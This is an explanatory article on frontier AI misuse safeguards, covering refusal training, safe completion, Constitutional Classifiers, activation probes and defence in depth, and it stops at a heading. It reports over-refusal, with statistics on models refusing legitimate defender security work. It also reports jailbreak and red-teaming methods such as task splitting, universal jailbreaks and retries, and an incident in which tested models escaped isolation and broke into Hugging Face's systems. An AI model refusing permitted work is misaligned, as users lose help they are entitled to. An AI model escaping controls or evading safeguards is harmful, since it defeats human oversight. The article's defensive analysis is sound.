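# Safeguards against misuse of frontier AI models: what they achieve, and what one benchmark run can show about them

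## How a provider tries to stop misuse

Misuse means a person using an AI model to do harm, for example to write malware, run a fraud or work out how to make a weapon. Companies that run frontier models, the most capable models of their time, try to prevent this. These providers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep their strongest models on computers they control. Users reach the models through an app or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. A safeguard is any measure a provider takes to prevent, detect or stop misuse. Providers rely mainly on three kinds. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Request classifiers are separate automated checks that can block an exchange. Usage policy enforcement means finding accounts that break the provider's rules and warning, restricting, banning or reporting them.

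Harm that a model does without any user asking for it is a separate problem from misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its own models, with reduced safeguards, when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Researchers classify such cases as misalignment or loss of control, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has separate teams for that problem and for misuse. Some tools work against both. For example, a check on a model's output can catch harm whether or not a user asked for it. But in misuse the adversary is a person, who can read about the safeguards, try again later or go to another provider.

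Misuse can do more harm as models become more capable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report on current practice from an association of AI developers, focuses its discussion of misuse on weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. In cybersecurity, the concern already applies to existing models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates the company's Astra model as able, given suitable tools and access, to find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. If the safeguards fail, an attacker who lacks the skill to do this could use the model to do it.

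### Dual use

Suppose a company learns that a program on its servers has a security flaw. Its engineer asks a model to write a short piece of code that triggers the flaw, to find out which servers are vulnerable and whether the repair worked. An intruder could send exactly the same request and use the code to break in. Knowledge or ability that has both harmless and harmful uses is called dual use. A model's knowledge of pathogens is also dual use, because it can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon.

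Because of dual use, no safeguard can simply block everything dangerous. A check based only on the request must treat the engineer and the intruder alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. If it blocks the engineer, it has stopped a harmless request, which is a false positive (also called over-refusal when the model itself declines). If it lets the intruder through, that is a false negative. Making a given check stricter generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and loosening it does the opposite.

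False positives can also do harm. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial frontier model, but the model refused the forensic work. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported at the time that the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the developer Z.ai that anyone can download. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, says that the switch delayed the response and that most organisations could not have made it. This is one incident, retold by a security vendor with a position to argue, but the defenders were clearly legitimate users who needed help urgently.

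### The path of a request

Providers take some measures before any request arrives. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026, lists two of these: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and testing the model before release to decide what protection it needs. The other measures act on users and their requests. Providers run different checks and combine them differently, but the request for exploit code would typically go through the following ones.

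**Account checks.** Before the user types anything, the provider may know who holds the account, where they connect from and what level of access they have. It can ask for proof of identity and open its more permissive models only to people who pass. OpenAI does this for security work through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, since June 2026 individual members with access to the most permissive models have had to turn on stronger login protection. Otherwise, an attacker who stole a defender's account would gain the defender's privileges. Account checks are the only safeguard that lets a provider distinguish a legitimate engineer from an attacker before either makes a request, but they don't show what the user will ask.

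**Input screening.** A request classifier scores the text of the request, sometimes together with the earlier conversation, and can stop the exchange before the model responds. But it has to predict how harmful the answer would be without seeing it. It may therefore miss an innocent-looking request that would draw a dangerous answer, or block an alarming one whose answer would be ordinary textbook material.

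**The model's own decision.** If the request passes, the model helps or declines, depending on its training. Because it writes the answer, it can also help with part of a request and leave out the rest. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the example of questions about violence, where the company wants its models to discuss history or prevention but omit operational instructions. With the security flaw, the model might explain the weakness and how to repair it without supplying working code. Some developers also apply small classifiers, called probes, to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a request. According to the Frontier Model Forum, probes may detect problems even when the request and reply both look harmless.

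**Output screening.** Another classifier checks the reply. In some systems it does this while the model is still generating, so the provider can cut the reply off partway. The classifier examines the answer itself, so it doesn't have to predict what the model will write. But it cannot determine the user's purpose from the reply, because an engineer and an intruder can use the same exploit code.

**Later review.** Some misuse becomes visible only over days or weeks. OpenAI points out that a single message can look harmless even when the pattern across several conversations does not. Its automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff review the flagged activity in context, including behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case, refer it for closer investigation or ban the user. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.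 Later review draws on more information than any live check, but it happens after the model has answered. It also depends on stored data, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider discards their data immediately. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI previewed in August for monitoring risky activity under those terms.

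### Three kinds of misuser

How well these layers work depends on who is trying to misuse the model. A casual misuser asks for something harmful more or less openly, perhaps out of anger or curiosity, and gives up after a refusal or two. A persistent one rewords the request, comes back on other days and opens a new account after a ban. A skilled misuser with resources understands both the subject and the models, and can pay for many accounts and make many attempts. These categories are loose, and a casual misuser may copy a trick that a skilled one has published. OpenAI lists repeated attempts and sophisticated evasion among its hard cases.

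Persistent or skilled attackers look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a response the safeguards should have prevented. Testers commonly measure how often attempts succeed with a benchmark run, which is one pass of a fixed set of test prompts through one system, scored by one grader on one date. The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the system answers in a way the grader counts as harmful.

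A safeguard can work much better against some people than others, partly because some people try more times. If a safeguard fails on 7 percent of tries, it stops someone who asks once 93 percent of the time. Someone who makes ten tries, each with the same independent chance of success, gets through at least once about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to an international report on AI safety, found that attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time, although the rate had been falling. Those figures come from AI developers' own reports and concern prompt injection, which means using specially designed inputs to get around a model's safeguards, so they are only a rough guide to misuse in general.

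An attacker's skill matters separately from the number of tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small open model and attacked them with automated searches. One classifier cut the attack success rate of one type of search from 74 percent to 3 percent, but another type, better suited to getting past it, succeeded 19 percent of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. The model was old and weakly protected, so we can infer little from these percentages about a frontier provider's system.

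Different layers therefore work against different misusers. A plain refusal may be enough to stop a casual misuser. Account review has the best chance of stopping a persistent one, because repeated attempts leave a record. A skilled misuser may leave little record, or may stop using the provider's service altogether.

### Where the safeguards do not reach

The safeguards described so far bind only people who use a model through its provider. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine, with no account to ban, no classifier unless they install one, and no log that anyone else can review. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that a surprisingly small amount of further training can undo it. Filtering the training data is somewhat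 harder to undo because the model never learned the material, though a user can sometimes supply what is missing.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Many people who download such models surely mean no harm, but Bianco says that state-sponsored attackers whom providers had banned moved their work to models they host themselves.

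A provider's safeguards are still useful because they restrict access to whatever the served models can do that downloadable ones cannot. Bengio and colleagues put the served models' lead at less than a year in November 2025, and Bianco argues that most of the gap in reasoning has since closed. A safeguard on the strongest model may therefore delay a skilled misuser by months. It can do more against a casual misuser, who is unlikely to set up a model at home.

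### Defence in depth

Every layer of protection has gaps, so providers use several at once, arranged so that harm requires all of them to fail. This approach is called defence in depth. It is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which harm gets through only if holes in all the slices line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which fully prevents infection alone. The principle is now standard in the industry, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, opens its outline with it.

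It is harder to say how much protection the stack gives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently. In that case, two layers that each miss 10 percent of harmful requests should together miss 1 percent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the calculation to ten protections that each fail one time in ten, which would all fail together only once in ten billion.

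That holds only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one layer does not change the chance of a miss by the next. Dung and Mai's opposite case is ten protections that always fail on the same occasions. The chance of total failure is then still one in ten, and nine of the ten add nothing. For two layers that check the same request, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula that covers everything in between:

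P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' separate failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer fails 10 percent of the time and the correlation is zero, both fail together 1 percent of the time, which is the result of simply multiplying the two rates. That figure rises to 5.5 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and to 10 percent at a correlation of 1. At 0.5, the second layer catches 45 percent of the first layer's failures, compared with 90 percent at zero correlation.

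In tests, combined safeguards tend not to fail independently of one another. When Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the failure rate of their combined safeguards from the separate rates, the estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to judge. Part of the reason is that some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, regardless of the safeguards used. Among pairs of safeguards that did not include the classifier, this accounted for 71 percent of the overlap in what got through. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of the actions they should have blocked, and both missed the same action in 5.2 percent of cases, compared with the 1.1 percent predicted if their failures were independent. When a layer of fixed rules was paired with one AI judge, the combined miss rate was close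 to the product of their separate rates.

Stacking layers also increases false positives, because a harmless request has to get past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83 percent of harmless test requests, compared with the 60 percent expected from the layers' separate refusal rates. No commercial service could run like that, so a provider has to make each layer less strict than it would if it used that layer alone.

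Yang's result suggests looking for layers that work in different ways. An input classifier and the model both respond to the wording of a request, so one well-chosen wording might get past both. Account review uses the user's identity and behaviour over time, which the wording of a single request does not change. But account review may still depend on other layers. At OpenAI, human reviewers look at what the automated systems have flagged, so they may never see a conversation that those systems miss.

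## Training the model to refuse

Refusal training is the only one of the three safeguards built into the model itself. A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of human writing. At that stage, it may continue a request for malware as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, which includes teaching it to decline harmful requests.

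### How the training works

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with suitable replies, such as a polite refusal, and adjust the model's weights to make such replies more probable. They also need to include harmless requests with helpful replies, or the model may learn to refuse any request that mentions a weapon.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own replies to many prompts, a scoring system gives each reply a reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. In older versions, the scores reflect choices between replies made by people or by another model that follows written principles. The model in training never sees the policy behind those scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that it therefore has to infer the policy from examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves it with a poor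 sense of where the limits are.

Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's name for teaching the model the policy directly. OpenAI starts with a model that reasons in writing before it answers and has had no safety training. It gives the model a prompt together with the relevant part of the policy, and records the reasoning and the answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy text from the prompts in the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy when the prompt doesn't include it. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a scoring model that has access to the policy.

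In OpenAI's published example, a user asks in disguised form how to take payments that the police cannot trace. In its written reasoning, the model identifies the real request and refers to the policy on illegal activity, then refuses. OpenAI reported that o1, a model it trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

These methods mostly taught the model to choose between answering and refusing, and the choice could depend too much on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to o3, another OpenAI model, for the same electrical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspiciously worded one outright, so someone planning harm could get the details by wording the request neutrally.

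OpenAI therefore began to reward safe answers instead of correct refusals, an approach it calls safe completion. The main test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest a safe alternative. It should still decline if the user states a harmful aim, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each reply is:

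r = h × s

Here h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for bomb-making instructions. A complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness, but it scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety, but if it scores only 0.1 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.1. A refusal that explains itself and offers a useful alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and get a reward of 0.6. (The helpfulness scores are invented for illustration.) This rewards the model for doing better than a bare "no". But the formula does not make safety an absolute limit, because a fully helpful answer with a minor violation, scored at 0.7 for safety, would get a higher reward than the careful refusal.

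Yuan and colleagues trained one version of a model with the older method and another with safe completion, keeping everything else the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on openly malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

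The team also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5, on 620 prompts related to biological risk. Of the answers judged unsafe, 42.7 percent of o3's and 14.7 percent of GPT-5's were rated moderately or highly harmful. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completion may explain only part of that drop. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models, but it also asked outside reviewers to compare answers without showing them its policy. They rated the two versions in the controlled experiment about equally safe. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30 percent.

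### Why refusal is a tendency and not a rule

Refusal training changes a model's weights so that the model is more likely to refuse requests that resemble those in training. A conventional program can apply a rule every time, for example by blocking any message that contains a certain word, but a trained model may not. Even a model that has learned the text of the policy has to recall it and apply it correctly, and nothing inside the model guarantees that it will.

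OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an article about the company's written standard for model behaviour, gives several reasons why the company's models fall short of the standard. Real use includes unusual situations that no training set can cover. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, for example by learning to decline requests that sound alarming rather than requests for dangerous help. It would then do well on tests full of alarming requests but fail to decline a dangerous request that was calmly worded. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps with this problem but does not fully solve it.

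There is some direct evidence that the old behaviour remains after training. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used examples from stronger models to teach six small open models to reason about a safety policy. Even when a trained model gave an unsafe answer, it had often reasoned about safety first, and it often answered the same prompt safely on another try.

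The researchers then compared each trained model with the original model, before training. When a trained model gave an unsafe answer, its internal activity was closer to the original model's than when it gave a safe one. When the researchers generated eight answers to each prompt and kept the one whose internal activity was least like the original model's, attack success rates fell by about 28 to 35 percent on average across three benchmarks. This suggests that training had suppressed the original behaviour without removing it. The models were far smaller than frontier models, so the size of the effect may differ in frontier models.

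The tendency to refuse can also persist after attempts to remove it. To measure what its Mythos 5.1 model could do at its most dangerous, Anthropic tested a version without the usual training against harmful use. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks.

### What refusal training achieves

Well-trained models now decline most harmful requests that a user makes in a single message. In September 2026 Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers and other clients, tried 1,849 single-message prompts on six models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports the results. People wrote the prompts, which covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model graded the replies and counted one as a violation if it served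 an attack and was specific enough to act on.

| Models in Scale's test | Share of prompts that drew a violation |
|---|---|
| Most permissive model (open-weight) | 44% |
| Every closed frontier model | under 16% |
| Best two closed models | under 1% |

Open-weight models, unlike closed ones, can be downloaded. The best two models gave a violating answer to at most 18 of the 1,849 prompts. With so few violations, a handful of grading errors would noticeably change their scores but could not explain the gap between them and the most permissive model.

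That gap may not come from refusal training alone. Closed models often have classifiers around them, and if Scale reached these models through their normal services, the results reflect both the classifiers and the refusal training. Scale also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells this kind of testing to frontier labs, businesses and governments. It wrote both the prompts and the scoring rules, and its clients may include companies whose models it tested. None of this makes the figures wrong, but they would be more convincing if an independent test with a different grader produced similar results.

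*Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, without its surrounding safeguards, refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, explains how OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests. OpenAI instructs attacker models to find prompts that get past earlier GPT models, then runs those prompts on the new model without the classifiers that protect it in normal use. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to produce training data, which tests whether the model can resist attacks unlike those it trained on.

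The two percentages aren't a fair measure of how much harder Astra is to jailbreak in general. The prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, so a low score for an earlier model partly reflects how OpenAI chose them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Astra's score is still good evidence of progress, because the model resists many attacks that worked on its predecessors.

The remaining 8.5 percent, about one in twelve of these hostile prompts, got past the model's own refusal. This figure doesn't measure how often Astra helps real users with harmful requests, since most users do not use an automated attacker to write their prompts. It also doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed against the full service, where a classifier might stop the exchange. Nor is it an upper limit, because someone who finds a prompt that works can use it again, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often than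 those in the set.

### Where refusal is weak

The harm from answering a dual-use request, such as the one for exploit code, depends on who is asking. OpenAI notes in its article on the Model Spec that the model rarely has full information about the user's situation or what they will do with the answer. Safe completion helps when a general answer is enough, but not much when a defender needs working code.

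**Tasks split into harmless-looking parts.** A harmful task can be split into smaller ones that each seem ordinary. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a proposal from the AI security company Irregular, describes refusal policies based on topic or stated intent as brittle against such splitting. Judging the answers instead of the requests doesn't solve the problem, because each answer may be harmless by itself. Within one conversation, the model can see what came before. Scale therefore scores conversations as a whole, and if three partial answers add up to a working tool, it treats the model as having supplied the tool. If the parts arrive in separate conversations, the model may see only one of them. OpenAI says it improved how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations, but handling that context depends on monitoring systems as well as on the model.

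**Long agent sessions.** An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often by running code and using other software. Its actions may do harm even if its final message is harmless, and the purpose of a task may become clear only partway through. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents and having security experts judge what the models build. Scale's test consists of 1,849 single messages, so it does not measure how models behave in long agent sessions.

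Providers do test longer interactions, with mixed results. OpenAI uses automated attackers that read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. At the strictest level, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training. Progress on single requests does not always carry over to long exchanges. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 gave harmless replies to most harmful single requests, but behaved much like the earlier Opus 4.8 in longer conversations. In some sensitive conversations, its replies were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

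### Refusing defenders

Scale's scoring rules also count over-refusal as a failure, and its testers write four versions of each topic to check that the model becomes more cautious only as the risk rises. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests.

Security professionals have the strongest complaint, since their work requires them to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), another study from Scale, draws on 2,390 requests made by defenders in a competition where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. They refused 43.8 percent of those about making systems harder to attack and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, but none about reading system logs.

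The models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the rate for other requests. The paper describes the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning, but the students wrote whatever they needed during the competition, so the tasks probably differed too. The meaning of the whole prompt predicted refusals well, while individual words predicted them little better than chance. The models seem to have responded to a general resemblance to harmful requests.

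The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the usual term for defenders), and 11.6 percent of those that did not. One possible explanation is that attackers often make the same claim, so the models learned to distrust it. When the researchers removed such claims from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. This drop may overstate the effect of removing the claims. If the researchers rewrote only refused prompts, the rate could not have risen, and the models might have answered some of those prompts on a second try even without the change.

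It is also unclear what the 12.2 percent covers. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary of the study, describes it as outright refusals, but the study's definition also includes deflections and vague answers. The study shows that over-refusal was a real problem for these defenders, but its rates don't measure how often current models refuse them.

More recent results suggest that training a model to handle harmful requests more safely does not always make it refuse more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to refuse harmless ones. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, however, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

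Bianco calls the effect of refusals on defenders a "safety penalty". If a model refuses during an attack, the analyst has to do the work by hand. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse, and to keep a fallback model ready or choose one that won't refuse. Oathout and colleagues add that refusing to explain how a common network-scanning tool works protects nobody, because an attacker can find the explanation elsewhere.

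Providers accept that they block some legitimate work. In an account of the safeguards on its Fable 5 model, Anthropic says that security professionals routinely carry out simulated attacks and develop exploits. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who does it and with what authorisation. Anthropic expects to block these activities until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. It also blocks some safer requests to reduce the chance of letting a dangerous one through. Its explanation mainly concerns classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to refusals by the model.

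OpenAI likewise said before Astra's release that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. At launch, OpenAI let Astra review code for security flaws and help repair them, but had it refuse to write exploits demonstrating them. OpenAI planned to relax this restriction for defenders through its Daybreak access programme. It also makes the model refuse more often for accounts it considers high-risk.

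The dispute depends largely on what help attackers can already get elsewhere, since a refusal protects little if a downloadable model gives the same help. Anthropic applies this test to security flaws. It aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix flaws that many models can find. By that standard, a provider should relax some refusals as other models catch up. But even if open-weight models have nearly caught up in reasoning, as Bianco argues, they may not match a model like Astra at finding and exploiting unknown flaws, which is where refusals protect the most.

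## Screening requests and replies with classifiers

For the most dangerous subjects, providers back up the model's own refusals with classifiers that screen requests. A classifier only has to sort text, so it can be much smaller than the model it protects. The provider can also retrain it or make it stricter without changing the model.

Anthropic has described two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers system, one from January 2025 and one from January 2026. Both mainly aim to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

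### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic starts with a list of rules in ordinary language, which it calls a constitution, describing what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The example list for chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and permits explanations of common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. Without rules on what to allow, a classifier tends to block harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

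A language model then turns the rules into training data. It writes requests that cover all the categories, along with harmful and harmless replies. Anthropic uses a model without refusal training for this, since an ordinary one would refuse to write many of the examples. Anthropic then has the examples translated, reworded or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. To reduce false positives, Anthropic also adds harmless requests from contractors.

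Next, Anthropic trains an existing language model to predict whether each example is harmful. The 2025 system used two such classifiers, one for the request and one for the reply. The reply classifier updated its score with every token (a word or part of a word), so the system could stop a harmful reply partway through.

The provider still has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks an exchange. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the false positive rate on conversations of several messages from a public chatbot dataset.

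### Which system the 2025 tests covered

Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of harmful requests. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only a specific behaviour. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a few scattered answers may not help much. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. In practice, the chance would be higher because an attacker can retry a failed step, and a jailbreak that works on one step is more likely to work on the next.

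The best-known figures from this work describe two different systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about weapons. Deliberately searching for failures like this is called red-teaming. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total (the central estimate is 4,720). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

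However, the prototype also refused about 44 percent of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No provider could offer such a system to the public, and its strictness probably explains part of its resistance.

Anthropic then built a more practical system with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. The reported increases of 0.38 percentage points in refusals and 23.7 percent in computing cost are for this system, which covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with automated attacks, not with the 3,000 hours of human effort. Of these attacks, 86 percent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them.

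The increase in refusals is uncertain. Anthropic measured it on 5,000 conversations, so 0.38 percentage points is about 19 of them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the research, describes the increase as not statistically significant. The narrow subject probably also helped keep refusals low. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74 percent.

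In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got through all eight questions, none of them in the first five days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

The participants had some advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Still, the result shows that a universal jailbreak was possible, although earlier testing had found none. AISI later developed a fully automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

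### Screening everything with a probe

The 2025 system scored requests and replies separately, so it could miss an exchange that was harmful only when read as a whole. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often, but it took 50 percent more computing power to run.

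To reduce computation, the researchers split screening into two stages. A first check that takes little computation screens all traffic, and only the exchanges it flags go on to the exchange classifier. The first check can be very sensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. OpenAI also uses two stages for some subjects. In its biology safeguards, a fast classifier first determines whether the content relates to biology.

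In Anthropic's final design, the cheap check is a probe on the main model's activations. At each token, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A higher z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. During training, the researchers average z over 16 tokens so that a spike on one word does not cause a false alarm.

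A probe that works during a reply is hard to train because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with the same text as a harmless one. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give such openings intermediate scores. The researchers therefore weight each token in proportion to eᶻ, using the averaged z, so that the tokens with the highest scores count most. A low score on a harmless opening then adds almost no penalty, even if harm follows later. A high score in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty, which suits a system where a single high score can interrupt a reply.

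The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations that the main model computes anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues based on Google's Gemma models, a probe on all the layers of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the exchange classifier. For those exchanges, the final score gives the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's a weight of 0.45. In tests on earlier red-team attempts, this kind of combination caught more attacks than either part alone. Scores from the probe and a separate classifier were also less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers. This fits Yang's finding that safeguards add more protection when they work in different ways.

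The researchers compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier (final design) | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

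A serious weakness here means a jailbreak that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The researchers report that the final design reduces computation fortyfold relative to the exchange classifier alone, which uses the most computation of any system in the table. Relative to the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1 percent for Opus 4, one of the company's larger models.

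The refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month of traffic to another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025. But the 2025 design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic when the researchers rebuilt it for this comparison, so the final design reduced refusals by about a third on that measure. Both two-stage systems use much less compute than the exchange classifier alone, but the one with the probe refuses slightly more.

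Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. A second would have doubled the discovery rate of serious weaknesses and made it higher than the exchange classifier's, so the ranking of the best systems is uncertain. Hours are also only a rough measure of effort, since attackers differ in skill and tools. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system that used a small classifier first, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

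### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false flags if harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the rest:

- Correct flags: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False flags: 0.0005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

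The classifier wrongly blocks only one harmless exchange in 2,000, but harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, about two-thirds of the exchanges it blocked would be harmful. The rates in this example are similar to those Anthropic has published, but the number of harmful exchanges is invented. A catch rate of 95 percent may also be too optimistic for skilled attackers, who can change their approach after each block.

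Whether so many false flags are acceptable depends on how the provider responds to flags. The example has about 53 false flags for every correct one, so if a flag only blocks one reply, about 53 people are slightly inconvenienced each time the classifier stops a seriously harmful exchange. That is reasonable if the exchange could have helped someone make a weapon, but not if it would only have produced a rude joke. Banning an account or calling the police because of one such flag would be wrong, since nearly all the people affected would be innocent. Having staff review every flag would be fairer but slow, since 5,095 flags at five minutes each would take about 425 hours.

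The same reasoning explains why the probe can flag so many exchanges. If it flagged 5.5 percent of the 10 million, it would send 550,000 to the second stage, and at most 100 of those would be seriously harmful. Refusing all 550,000 would make the service much worse, but checking them again takes little compute.

Classifiers also wrongly flag some users more often than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false positives more noticeably for chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist may therefore be wrongly flagged much more often than the average user.

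### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

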